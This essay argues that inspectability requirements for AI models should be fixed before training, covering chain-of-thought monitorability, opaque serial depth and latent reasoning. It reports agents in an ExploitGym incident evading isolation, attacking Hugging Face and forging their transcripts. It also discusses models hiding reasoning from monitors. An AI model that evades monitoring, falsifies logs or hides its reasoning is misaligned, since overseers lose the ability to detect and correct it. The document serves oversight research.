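# Why inspectability requirements have to be fixed before a model is built

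## What inspecting a model involves, and when its limits are set

Inspecting an AI model means finding out what it is doing and why, using the evidence that the model and its training leave. Developers and outside examiners do this before release, in a planned examination called an audit. They also do it while the model is in use and after something has gone wrong. A model's inspectability is how much they can find out. It varies considerably between models, and much of the difference comes from decisions the developer made long before anyone had a reason to inspect the model.

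An inquiry from the summer of 2026 illustrates what inspecting a model can involve. On 8 July OpenAI started a series of cybersecurity experiments, called ExploitGym, with tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that act on their own through software tools. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to Redwood Research, a safety research group that took part in the inquiry, about 1,200 of them nevertheless sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists three investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood, who worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total.

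OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but apart from those and the message board, METR had little other evidence. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, reviewed the published reports and found no sign that anyone had examined the internal computation of the main model involved, a research model that METR could not query. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not query it either. The transcripts were also imperfect evidence, because the agents had looked into ways of faking or deleting them, and METR found successful forgeries, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

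METR wants outside researchers to have much more access next time. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, in a proper root-cause investigation they would run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and check whether particular training runs had reinforced it. That could take weeks or months, and it requires materials that must already exist when the investigation starts. The transcripts were informative because the developer had built the models in a way that led them to do much of their reasoning in text. Tracing a behaviour back to a training run requires logs and saved copies of the model from that run, which may have ended a year before the incident.

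### The parts of a model

A large language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. Its architecture is the layout of the computation, which specifies how many layers of arithmetic there are, what each layer receives from the others, and where the model keeps its memory. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that fill in this layout. Training adjusts the weights, and in most systems they stay fixed afterward. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes an input, and they differ from one input to the next.

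In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training turns this predictor into something usable. A large part of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reasoning models also write a chain of thought (CoT), which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer or action. The CoT is worth taking seriously as evidence mainly because every token of it goes back into the model as input, so it serves as the model's working memory as well as a commentary for the reader.

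Developers increasingly have to put such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence, including that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers and that monitors would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred. Developers have to support the claim about incentives largely with training records, and the claim about detection holds only if the model reasons in a form that someone can read.

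### Where an inspector can look

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, distinguishes four surfaces to inspect: external actions, chain of thought, internal activations, and messages between agents. Messages are similar enough to actions to be grouped with them. Investigating the causes of a model's behavior also requires its training record.

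A model's actions are the commands it runs, the files it changes and the answers it gives. They show what happened but often not why, since a file deleted by mistake looks much like one deleted on purpose. Jordan Taylor of AISI calls monitoring actions alone a floor for oversight. This kind of monitoring works for tasks where a harmful action is obviously incriminating.

A model's written reasoning often shows why it gave an answer. Arav Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* describes an experiment in which eleven models received hints along with their questions. The models readily followed simple hints, including wrong ones. When a hint took real computation to use, they had to work it out in the chain of thought, where a reader could see it. This kind of evidence is weaker when a model can perform well without writing out any reasoning (no-CoT capability) or can shape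 its written reasoning on instruction (CoT controllability). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses these two abilities as stand-ins for monitorability, the degree to which an overseer can identify a given aspect of a model's behaviour from the available evidence. OpenAI concedes that they are imperfect stand-ins. A model that scores high on both has less need to write honest and complete reasoning, but it could still do so.

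A model's internal activity consists of its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. The simplest way to read them is with a linear probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise one property of the model's state from these numbers. Reading activations does not rely on the model's written output, but it does require tools that can separate the concepts in them. Superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, makes those concepts overlap. According to Taylor, developers have begun to use probes in some products, but the more advanced methods are not yet mature enough for broad safety-critical use.

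The training record consists of the data, the rewards, the logs and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Dhoot used checkpoints to investigate at which stage of training OLMo-3, an openly published model, began to follow hints and conceal that it had. Tests on the finished model could show that the behaviour exists, but not when it began.

### The order of decisions, and what it costs to undo them

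*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) mentions added human checks, changes to data pipelines, modifications to the model and full retraining as ways to intervene when a system is hard to oversee. The remedies for poor inspectability, from least to most expensive, are a change of settings, a new post-training run, and training the whole model again. Which one a developer needs depends mostly on how early the decision that limited inspection was made.

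| Stage | What the developer decides | Inspection most affected | Cost of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Whether reasoning and memory pass through text | Written reasoning, internal activity | Full retraining |
| Data | What the model learns from, and what records to keep | Training record, written reasoning | Full retraining for pretraining data, a new post-training run for later data; lost records may be gone for good |
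| Pretraining | How good a predictor to build, and which checkpoints to save | Written reasoning, training record | Full retraining |
| RL | Which behaviour earns reward | Written reasoning, actions | A new post-training run |
| Deployment | Monitoring, logging, reasoning effort, learning during use | All four | A change of settings, unless the weights change in use |

Architecture comes first because the weights only make sense within it. It also limits how long a chain of computation can run without passing through readable text, and this maximum length is called opaque serial depth. OpenAI found that some architectural changes make a model better at reasoning without a chain of thought. How a system stores memories is a similar choice. Today's systems mostly store memories and exchange messages as text, but Taylor warns that future ones might store them as vectors, which are lists of numbers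 that an investigator cannot read directly.

The choice of training data can have unintended effects. Developers now train on a good deal of text written by other models, and OpenAI reports that such data can increase CoT controllability. Data also matters in RL. Earlier researchers had noticed that written reasoning sometimes became more faithful early in RL on tasks with checkable answers, even though nobody was trying to make it so. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju tested this across several model families and kinds of training data in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026). They found that the improvement was real but far from universal. It depended heavily on the data, and diversity was critical.

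Pretraining aims to lower a model's perplexity, the usual measure of a pretrained model. For a text of *N* tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that lower perplexity goes with better reasoning without a chain of thought (CoT), and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for a strong correlation. To reverse the decision to lower perplexity, a developer would have to train a worse predictor on purpose. Hardly anyone would do that to a finished model, so a limit on no-CoT capability probably won't exist unless it is planned from the start.

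RL comes later and is easier to redo, given a checkpoint from before the run. Its effects are also less settled. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported low controllability across frontier reasoning models and presented this as reassuring. Eight months later, OpenAI found that RL can raise controllability. The findings are compatible, because the March result measured only the models of that time and gave no assurance about later ones.

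Most decisions made at deployment can be switched on or off later. OpenAI's system for monitoring chains of thought was not running during the Hugging Face attack, but it was in use by the time the company reported on the attack. Henry quotes OpenAI's estimate that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Adding this kind of monitor does not require retraining the model it watches. The exception is a model that keeps learning while people use it. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that evaluators normally test a fixed object, and a model that keeps learning is no longer fixed. Deployment is another stage of training for such a model, so its effects are as hard to reverse as those of earlier training.

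### The argument in four premises

The case for settling inspectability requirements before a model exists can be put like this:

1. Inspection relies on properties of models that nobody guaranteed.
2. Decisions early in development set those properties.
3. Reversing those decisions later is expensive.
4. Pressure to release the model grows once the developer has spent the money.

If all of this is true, a developer who first asks about inspection when the model is finished will tend to accept whatever inspection the model happens to allow. The developer can avoid this by writing down the requirement before building the model. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by researchers from several AI companies and safety groups, gave milder advice, recommending that frontier developers consider how their development decisions affect the readability of the reasoning.

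Evidence could overturn any of the four premises. The premise that early decisions set the relevant properties is only partly true. Architecture and pretraining set many of them, but RL and deployment settings account for others, and requirements about those can wait.

There is direct evidence against the claim about expense. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra post-training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They tried it on three models with deliberately degraded reasoning: one with compressed chains of thought, one that had learned to evade a monitor, and one fine-tuned on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three, but their defects came from later training, so the result doesn't show whether developers can undo an architecture that lets a model reason without text. *Monitoring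 Monitorability* describes another way to avoid the expense. It found that a smaller model working at higher reasoning effort matched a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor. Where such a substitute exists, reversal is only inconvenient, because the developer uses more compute each time the model runs but does not have to retrain.

There is little evidence that the pressure to release a model grows with spending on it. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, warns that technical and commercial pressures could end the ability to inspect models by reading their reasoning. This supports the claim that pressure exists, but doesn't show whether it grows with spending. The premise is still plausible, even if developers reason correctly about sunk costs. Before training, a developer is choosing between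 designs, but afterwards, choosing the more inspectable one means setting aside a finished model and paying for a second training run while rivals release theirs.

UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge during development, which favours early requirements even if release pressure stays flat. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, so a requirement that applied only at release would not have covered it.

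For the argument to hold, someone must also know before training which properties a later inspector will need and be able to measure them, conditions missing from the list. Otherwise an early requirement may protect the wrong thing at considerable cost.

### "Loss of Oversight"

The best supported of the four premises is that inspection rests on properties that are not guaranteed, and most of the support comes from one document. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for UK AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines what current oversight depends on and how it might fail. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from frontier developers, government, NGOs and academia, as well as a literature review and the team's own analysis. It concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes, and that newer methods are not ready to take over. AISI says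 that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. But they work because models reason in text, have limited ability to game their evaluations and represent things internally in ways people can interpret, and none of these properties is guaranteed to hold for the next generation.

The report identifies more than twenty pathways by which oversight could degrade and rates the likelihood and severity of each. Likelihood is the chance that a problem reaches its stated severity before AI research and development is fully automated. It is rated on the scale British intelligence analysts use, where "likely" means 55–75%. Severity has four levels, from low to extremely high. A pathway at the top level would substantially compromise a whole channel of oversight and leave no clear fallback. Taylor adds that the ratings do not cover systems far beyond human ability.

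These are informed people's expectations, gathered in 25 interviews, rather than measurements. AISI has since begun measuring the properties behind monitorability in its tests of unreleased frontier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in December that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. The trend may be going unrecorded elsewhere, because developers do not routinely track many of them. Safety cases can also rest on unexamined assumptions. Google DeepMind had argued that its models were incapable of scheming, partly on the assumption that AI systems would be overseen at least as well as human employees are. The external reviewers objected in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that this baseline was "asserted, not demonstrated".

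Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers state which properties their safety claims rely on, forecast whether those properties will last, and design systems to preserve oversight where possible. In practice, this means keeping reasoning and memory in text, exempting the most fragile sources of evidence from training, and storing enough logs to reproduce an incident. The recommendations are the team's own judgement, and the experts they interviewed may not all endorse them.

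The experts disagreed about several questions that affect how much early requirements matter. One was whether monitoring actions, together with safeguards that block or roll back suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm. If it will, a developer can rely on measures that require only a change of settings, and the case for constraining the design is weaker. Another was how much can be learned from a model's behavior in honeypots, which are staged pre-release tests that tempt it to misbehave. Some doubted that training a model to be honest or to reason openly would carry over from the training environment to real use. The experts also disagreed about how far models will come to rely on concepts that people do not share, and how much harm that would do.

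The experts' most important disagreement for design was over whether architectures built for latent reasoning will become dominant. Latent reasoning takes place in a model's internal numbers and never becomes text. If these architectures do become dominant, one of the strongest current sources of oversight will disappear, in UK AISI's assessment, and a developer who regretted the change would have to retrain the model.

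## How architecture sets how much reasoning can stay unwritten

Current models write down much of their reasoning because their architecture gives them few other ways to think for long. Latent-reasoning designs would loosen that constraint, some slightly and others almost completely. A developer can estimate by how much from the design alone, and in 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind and Redwood Research each published a method for doing so.

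### Why long reasoning passes through text

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which produce each token in one pass up a stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer beneath it and can also use stored activations from earlier tokens, but only those from lower in the stack. Information therefore moves up the stack or forward to later tokens. Only the token the model has just written gets from the top of the stack back to the bottom.

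The number of layers in a model limits how many steps it can take in a row without writing. If a problem needs a thousand steps, each depending on the result of the one before, a model with fifty layers can't fit the whole chain into one pass, so it has to write intermediate results as tokens and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* concludes that on hard enough tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and adds that people can, by default, understand what it writes there.

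The architecture guarantees only that some information passes through the tokens, so a model could in principle give its tokens meanings that human readers wouldn't recognize. Current models mostly don't, because pretraining on human text strongly biases them toward using words the way people do.

Models also write out reasoning that they could have done silently. Inspectors can rely on this tendency less than on a need to write reasoning out, because a penalty on long answers might remove it, or the model might stop if it learns that someone is reading. The need lasts as long as the architecture stays the same and the task stays too hard for a single pass. Monitors have caught models stating in their reasoning that they were about to cheat on a test, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* acknowledges that nobody knows how much of this success came from the need and how much from the tendency.

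Even when a model needs to write out reasoning to complete a task, it might write only the innocent part and do the incriminating part in its activations, if that part is short enough. Some harmful actions also take little thought. According to the paper, many of the gravest probably require extended reasoning, especially those that involve planning and avoiding detection, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server, but this remains an open question.

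### Opaque serial depth

To apply this argument to a particular model, we need to know how long a chain of reasoning fits between two tokens. Counting layers doesn't measure this consistently, because some layers do several operations in a row and others do one, and engineers disagree about whether a minor step such as normalisation (rescaling the numbers to a standard range) counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) takes its measure from complexity theory instead.

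They treat a network as a circuit, which breaks a calculation into simple operations called gates and connects them with wires that never form a loop. They permit two kinds of gate:

- an associative operation on two numbers, such as addition, multiplication, maximum or minimum;
- a function of one number that follows a smooth formula on each part of its range. An example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

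The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures only consecutive work. Adding *n* numbers, for instance, requires a depth of about log₂ *n*, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on.

Many circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest one:

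Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of size poly(*S*) of [ max over paths *P* in *C* of Length(*P*) ]

Here *f* is the function the network computes, and *S* is the number of parameters, or weights, in the network. The size condition means that the number of gates can grow no faster than some polynomial in *S*. Without it, we could replace the network with a huge lookup table that lists the output for every possible input. Such a table can be shallower than the network, but we can't infer from it how much serial reasoning the network does.

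The last step is to mark the points where a person could read the information being passed along. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call these interpretable nodes. In an ordinary language model, they are the tokens, including those in the chain of thought. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two interpretable nodes that passes through no other interpretable node. A model that writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning does a lot of serial computation, but its opaque serial depth is only that of one forward pass.

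Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a very small network. It takes one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four neurons each, and returns one number.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (depth 1) and applies ReLU (1), which makes 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds the four products (log₂ 4 = 2) and applies ReLU (1), which makes 4.
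- The output neuron multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For a network of realistic size, finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, so researchers find any circuit that works and report its depth as an upper bound. A low figure is therefore more informative than a high one, which may only mean that nobody has found a shallower circuit yet.

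### The figures for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. *T* is the number of tokens in the model's context, the text it can process at once.

| Model | Layers | Depth formula | Depth at full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
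| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

The 1B model's entry of 4,490 is the sum of the depths of its parts. Of its 26 layers, 22 attend to at most 512 tokens and add 169 each. The other four attend to the whole context of *T* tokens and add 151 + 2 log₂ *T* each. The layers therefore total 22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2 log₂ *T*) = 4322 + 8 log₂ *T*. Looking up the input token adds 19, the final normalisation adds 17, and computing the next-token scores adds 12, which brings the total to 4370 + 8 log₂ *T*. At the full context of 32,768 (2¹⁵) tokens, 8 log₂ *T* is 120, which gives 4,490.

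Ordinary scaling increases depth slowly. The largest model in the table has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. Doubling the context of the 1B model would add 8 to its depth.

The team also released a program that does the calculation in seconds. Its estimates are about 28% higher than the hand-worked figures, but it needs only the architecture, so a developer can run it before building the model. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many parallel sub-networks, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has a similar number of active parameters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took this as a sign that mixture-of-experts designs are probably shallower.

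The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and a context of 512 tokens, while Gemma 3 12B had 48 layers and its full context of about 128,000 tokens. The difference in context hardly matters, because by the hand-worked formula, cutting Gemma's context to 512 tokens would lower its figure by only 128. The difference in layers matters a lot. If Gemma had 28 layers, its figure would be around 6,600, which would remove more than half of the gap.

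A later calculation with the same program gave the opposite result. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) report 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for the larger version without experts. They explain that the program counts a sorting step that exists only for efficiency and adds no real depth. It is still unclear whether using experts makes a model shallower, and anyone who wanted to hold a developer to a number would have to check what the program had counted.

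### Designs that lift the limit

Depth grows differently in other architectures. The table below follows the analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and its formulas leave out constant factors. *L* is the number of layers, *D* is the number of values in each activation vector, *T* is the number of tokens and *R* is the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | How information can travel without being readable | Growth of opaque serial depth |
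|---|---|---|
| Transformer with written reasoning | Up the layers, once per token | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | Up the layers and along the tokens | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Continuous latent chain of thought | From the top layer back to the bottom at every step | *L* × *R* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Persistent opaque memory | Through stored vectors, from one query to the next | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

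A recurrent network passes a running state from each token to the next, so its longest hidden path grows with the length of the text. A continuous latent chain of thought lengthens the path further, because each reasoning step adds the depth of the whole network. In Coconut, a method from Meta, the model takes the final hidden state of one pass (the activations of its top layer) and uses it as the next input, where a token would normally go. A model with a persistent memory made of vectors can read an old entry, process it and write it back, then do the same on later queries, so the hidden path has no built-in limit.

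Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 4,490, of which its layers account for 4,442. Running the model through its layers twice before it writes each token, a technique called looping, would increase the depth to 4,490 + 4,442 = 8,932. Four passes would increase it to 17,816, well above the depth of the 27B model. If the model instead passed its hidden state along for 1,000 steps without writing anything readable, the depth would be about 1,000 × 4,490, or 4.49 million. That is 385 times the depth of the 27B model, although the 1B model has only a small fraction of the parameters.

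Developers have a reason to want this, because a token carries far less information than the hidden state behind it. Each Gemma 3 token is drawn from a vocabulary of 262,144, so it carries at most 18 bits. The hidden state in the 1B model consists of 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, built a model that keeps this information by combining each token it writes with the hidden state from the top of the stack and feeding the result back in at the bottom. The model still writes ordinary text, and the change adds less than 1% to the arithmetic per token.

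The models were small, with one billion parameters, and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens. They matched or came close to standard transformers trained on roughly one and a half times as much data, and they often wrote shorter reasoning. Wang and colleagues had predicted the shorter reasoning, since a model that can hold intermediate results in its hidden state has less need to write them out, but they call the evidence preliminary.

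The paper also points out that the total serial depth of generating a text scales the same way in its design as in a standard transformer, since a thousand tokens take a thousand passes in both. But in a standard transformer, the longest chain of computation has to go through a readable token after every pass. The paper's design adds a second route that runs alongside the tokens and never becomes text, and opaque serial depth measures that route.

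Developers may not settle the architecture at the start, because they could turn a conventional model into a latent-reasoning one late in pretraining. Wang and colleagues used the ordinary objective for about the first three-quarters of training and added the feedback only afterwards, and they say that a run can begin from a standard checkpoint. A requirement that covered only the initial design would miss such a conversion. Late conversion is also easier to reverse, because a developer who had kept the checkpoint from before the switch would only have to redo the last part of the run.

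### NLS depth, a version that can be settled in advance

These calculations depend on which nodes count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that this takes judgement. They suggest two ways of deciding. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node's contents, which requires a trained model. The other is to ask what training optimised the node to do. Text that a model learned to write by imitating people is probably readable, but reinforcement learning for task success makes this less likely by an unknown amount.

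Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, tried to remove most of the judgement. Their version, an early form of which appeared on Redwood Research's blog in September 2026, is NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node-separated depth". A node counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

1. Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that node. This can be text, but also code, images or audio.
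2. The node can output only tokens whose meanings come from that pretraining, apart from a few markers with a fixed meaning.
3. Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data.

The condition on outputs rules out Coconut, as well as methods that invent tokens with no meaning in any human language or blend several tokens into one input. The condition on modification stops a developer from translating hidden states into ordinary-looking words and back again at the next step, which would produce text while the reasoning stayed latent. Sheffield and colleagues add that the other conditions imply that training must not send error signals backwards through the node, because this would tune the tokens to be useful to the next pass regardless of what they mean to a reader.

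NLS depth depends on the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment, so a developer can work it out before training starts. It doesn't depend on how the finished model's reasoning reads. Ordinary post-training, including prompting, reinforcement learning and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), therefore leaves it unchanged, even if a harsh length penalty makes the chain of thought impossible to follow.

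Sheffield and colleagues chose this to distinguish current ways of building models from radical departures, and because they saw no clear point at which more reinforcement learning makes readable text unreadable. They considered requiring the chain of thought to stay legible, or requiring the model to perform equally well when another system paraphrases its reasoning. Neither requirement can be checked before training. A legibility rule would also encourage developers to train the reasoning to look clean, which could make it a less accurate record of how the model reaches its answers.

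Because of this choice, a low NLS depth shows only that a model has to write during long reasoning, not that anyone can understand what it writes. The measure can also miss skills that a model picks up from other models. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a shallow model distilled from a deep one might inherit skills it could not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its reasoning, and they want developers to disclose such distillation.

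The two methods also give different numbers for the same model. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to be any function of two 32-bit values, in a circuit of at most 10²⁶ gates, so several operations can often merge into one. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954, less than half of 4,490. They recommend that developers with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated in the same way. For a standard transformer they offer an approximation:

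NLS depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

In this formula, *d* is the model's width, *S* is now the context length, and the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B it gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, which is close to the detailed result.

Across open models, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a written chain of thought that had a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, and they expect it to double only every three to four years if current trends in computing power continue. Looping a model's layers twice would double it immediately. Some press reports attributed this technique to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In one variant, the loops also share stored activations, so late loops on one token can feed early loops on the next. Depth then grows with every token, even if each token gets only a few loops.

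The measure has at least one clear flaw, which is that it can count steps that could not carry hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, runs a repetitive normalisation routine twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. But the routine handles only 16 numbers at a time and contains nothing learned, so no hidden reasoning could take place in it. Sheffield and colleagues treat this as a misclassification that a developer could easily explain. They consider Kimi-K3, whose high figure comes from a form of recurrent attention, somewhat concerning.

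Opaque serial depth also measures the length of the longest hidden chain of reasoning better than the total amount of hidden reasoning. Redwood Research, in proposing that developers disclose such figures, calls it an incomplete proxy for agents that communicate through hidden states. If models are already deeply recurrent, connecting a thousand of them this way may barely change the longest path, but it greatly increases the amount of unreadable computation.

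### DiffusionGemma as a test case

DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that Google released in June 2026, shows how much can depend on the choice of readable nodes. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, but DiffusionGemma starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes along the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the tokens it predicts are likely there.

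Engels and colleagues calculated its opaque serial depth under both assumptions. If nobody can read the vectors, all 48 steps form a single hidden path and the depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model with the same underlying architecture. If the vectors are readable, the hidden path ends after each step and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The high figure is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.

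To find out which assumption was closer to the truth, the team removed almost everything from the vectors. The model maintained its scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science when the team kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability of at least 3%. The rest of the vectors' content was therefore unnecessary for these tasks.

To test whether a reader could make sense of the remaining tokens, Engels and colleagues ran 800 prompts from real users and compared the intermediate tokens with the finished text. Under the 3% rule, more than 85% of the intermediate tokens matched or resembled the final word at that position or a nearby one, even in the earliest steps, so they were mostly guesses at the answer. The rule that kept eight tokens did worse because one token usually dominates late in the process and the other seven look like noise. The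 team couldn't rule out that this apparent noise carries information.

DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on a set of tests of how monitorable its written output is, although it wrote less. But most of these answers filled several canvases, and DiffusionGemma works like an ordinary model from one canvas to the next. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much reasoning could stay hidden within a single canvas, and future models may have much larger canvases.

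Someone can also read each snapshot without being able to follow the reasoning. In one test, the model had to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, giving the answer first. It wrote 9, filled in its reasoning further along, and then changed the answer to 8. In another test, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs it wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and only then replaced it. The calculation depended on the 3, but someone who saw only the finished text would not know it had been there.

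Under the definition from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, tests on a finished model can justify counting its vectors as readable, which reduces DiffusionGemma's depth by a factor of about 26. Such tests can't change NLS depth, because the vectors were never part of the vocabulary that the model learned in pretraining. Sheffield and colleagues think the interpretability work is worthwhile but expect such methods to become less effective as models grow.

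DiffusionGemma is good evidence that researchers can sometimes establish readability after training. But Engels and colleagues attribute much of their success to a design feature that builds each vector from the model's own token representations and so keeps it close to words. They caution that a different design, or a large amount of reinforcement learning, could make the vectors much more opaque.

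### How readable latent reasoning is so far

Opaque serial depth would matter much less if people could reliably translate hidden reasoning into words. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence that this might be possible. In it, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used Coconut and a related method, CODI, to train two small language models, with 124 million and about one billion parameters, to reason in six hidden vectors instead of written steps. They then converted each vector into its ten closest vocabulary tokens and searched these for the steps of a known correct solution.

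On school arithmetic problems that the models got right, the search found a complete solution in their vectors 65% to 93% of the time. It found solutions taken from unrelated problems in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the matches weren't just a result of searching too many tokens. But the high rates depend on a generous rule that lets the search take numbers from the question. Without that rule, the rate for three of the four models fell to between 8% and 17%, because their vectors contained intermediate results but rarely the numbers used to calculate them.

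Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded steps changed to match. For Coconut, the share of problems with a verified solution was up to 49 percentage points lower in the larger model than in the smaller one. For CODI, the share hardly changed. On logic puzzles, there was almost nothing to decode, since the models gave nearly the same answers without the hidden steps.

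The training method may explain much of the readability. Coconut and CODI both learn from worked solutions written as steps, so it isn't surprising that their hidden reasoning resembles those steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that their tools may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, and the full-bandwidth transformer is one.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) makes a stronger case that hidden reasoning can be read. It reports that, in models of up to eight billion parameters, hidden reasoning vectors encode meaningful steps, and that shifting these vectors along directions identified by probes improved the models' reasoning without retraining. This is better evidence than decoding alone because it suggests that the directions play a part in how the model reaches its answer.

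*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compares latent reasoning models with closely matched models that lack the latent mechanism. Patterns that earlier researchers had interpreted as signs of latent reasoning also appeared in the models without the mechanism, and some appeared even in untrained models. Finding a sensible-looking pattern in a model's vectors is therefore not enough to show that the model reasons in the way the pattern suggests.

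Fatima found a similar problem with probes in *When Depth Adds Nothing*. She trained a tiny looped model on a task whose input sometimes gave away how to earn the reward, and put a probe at every loop. All the probes scored perfectly, but so did a probe given only the input, before the model had done any reasoning, and so did probes on the model before reinforcement learning. The probes were detecting the leak in the input, so their scores were not evidence of what happened in the loops.

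## Why GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported at the same time that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was more capable than Sol, its training was different, and its architecture had reportedly changed too. Anyone setting requirements before a model is built needs to know which of these differences made Astra harder to monitor, because a developer can set a limit on architecture before training starts but can hardly promise that the next model won't be more capable.

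### The dispute over recurrent depth

Two days before the release, the technology news outlet *The Information* cited an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development in reporting that the model used "recurrent depth", another name for looping a model's layers. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that looping is commercially appealing because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. It also lets the model think for longer before it has to write anything down.

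Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He gathered from the report that Astra looped only a little. His main worry was that OpenAI or a rival would next increase the looping until models reasoned almost entirely in their activations. He also pointed to the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which had forged parts of their transcripts. If they had been able to plan at length in their activations, he argued, they could have kept up an elaborate false story without revealing it in their written reasoning.

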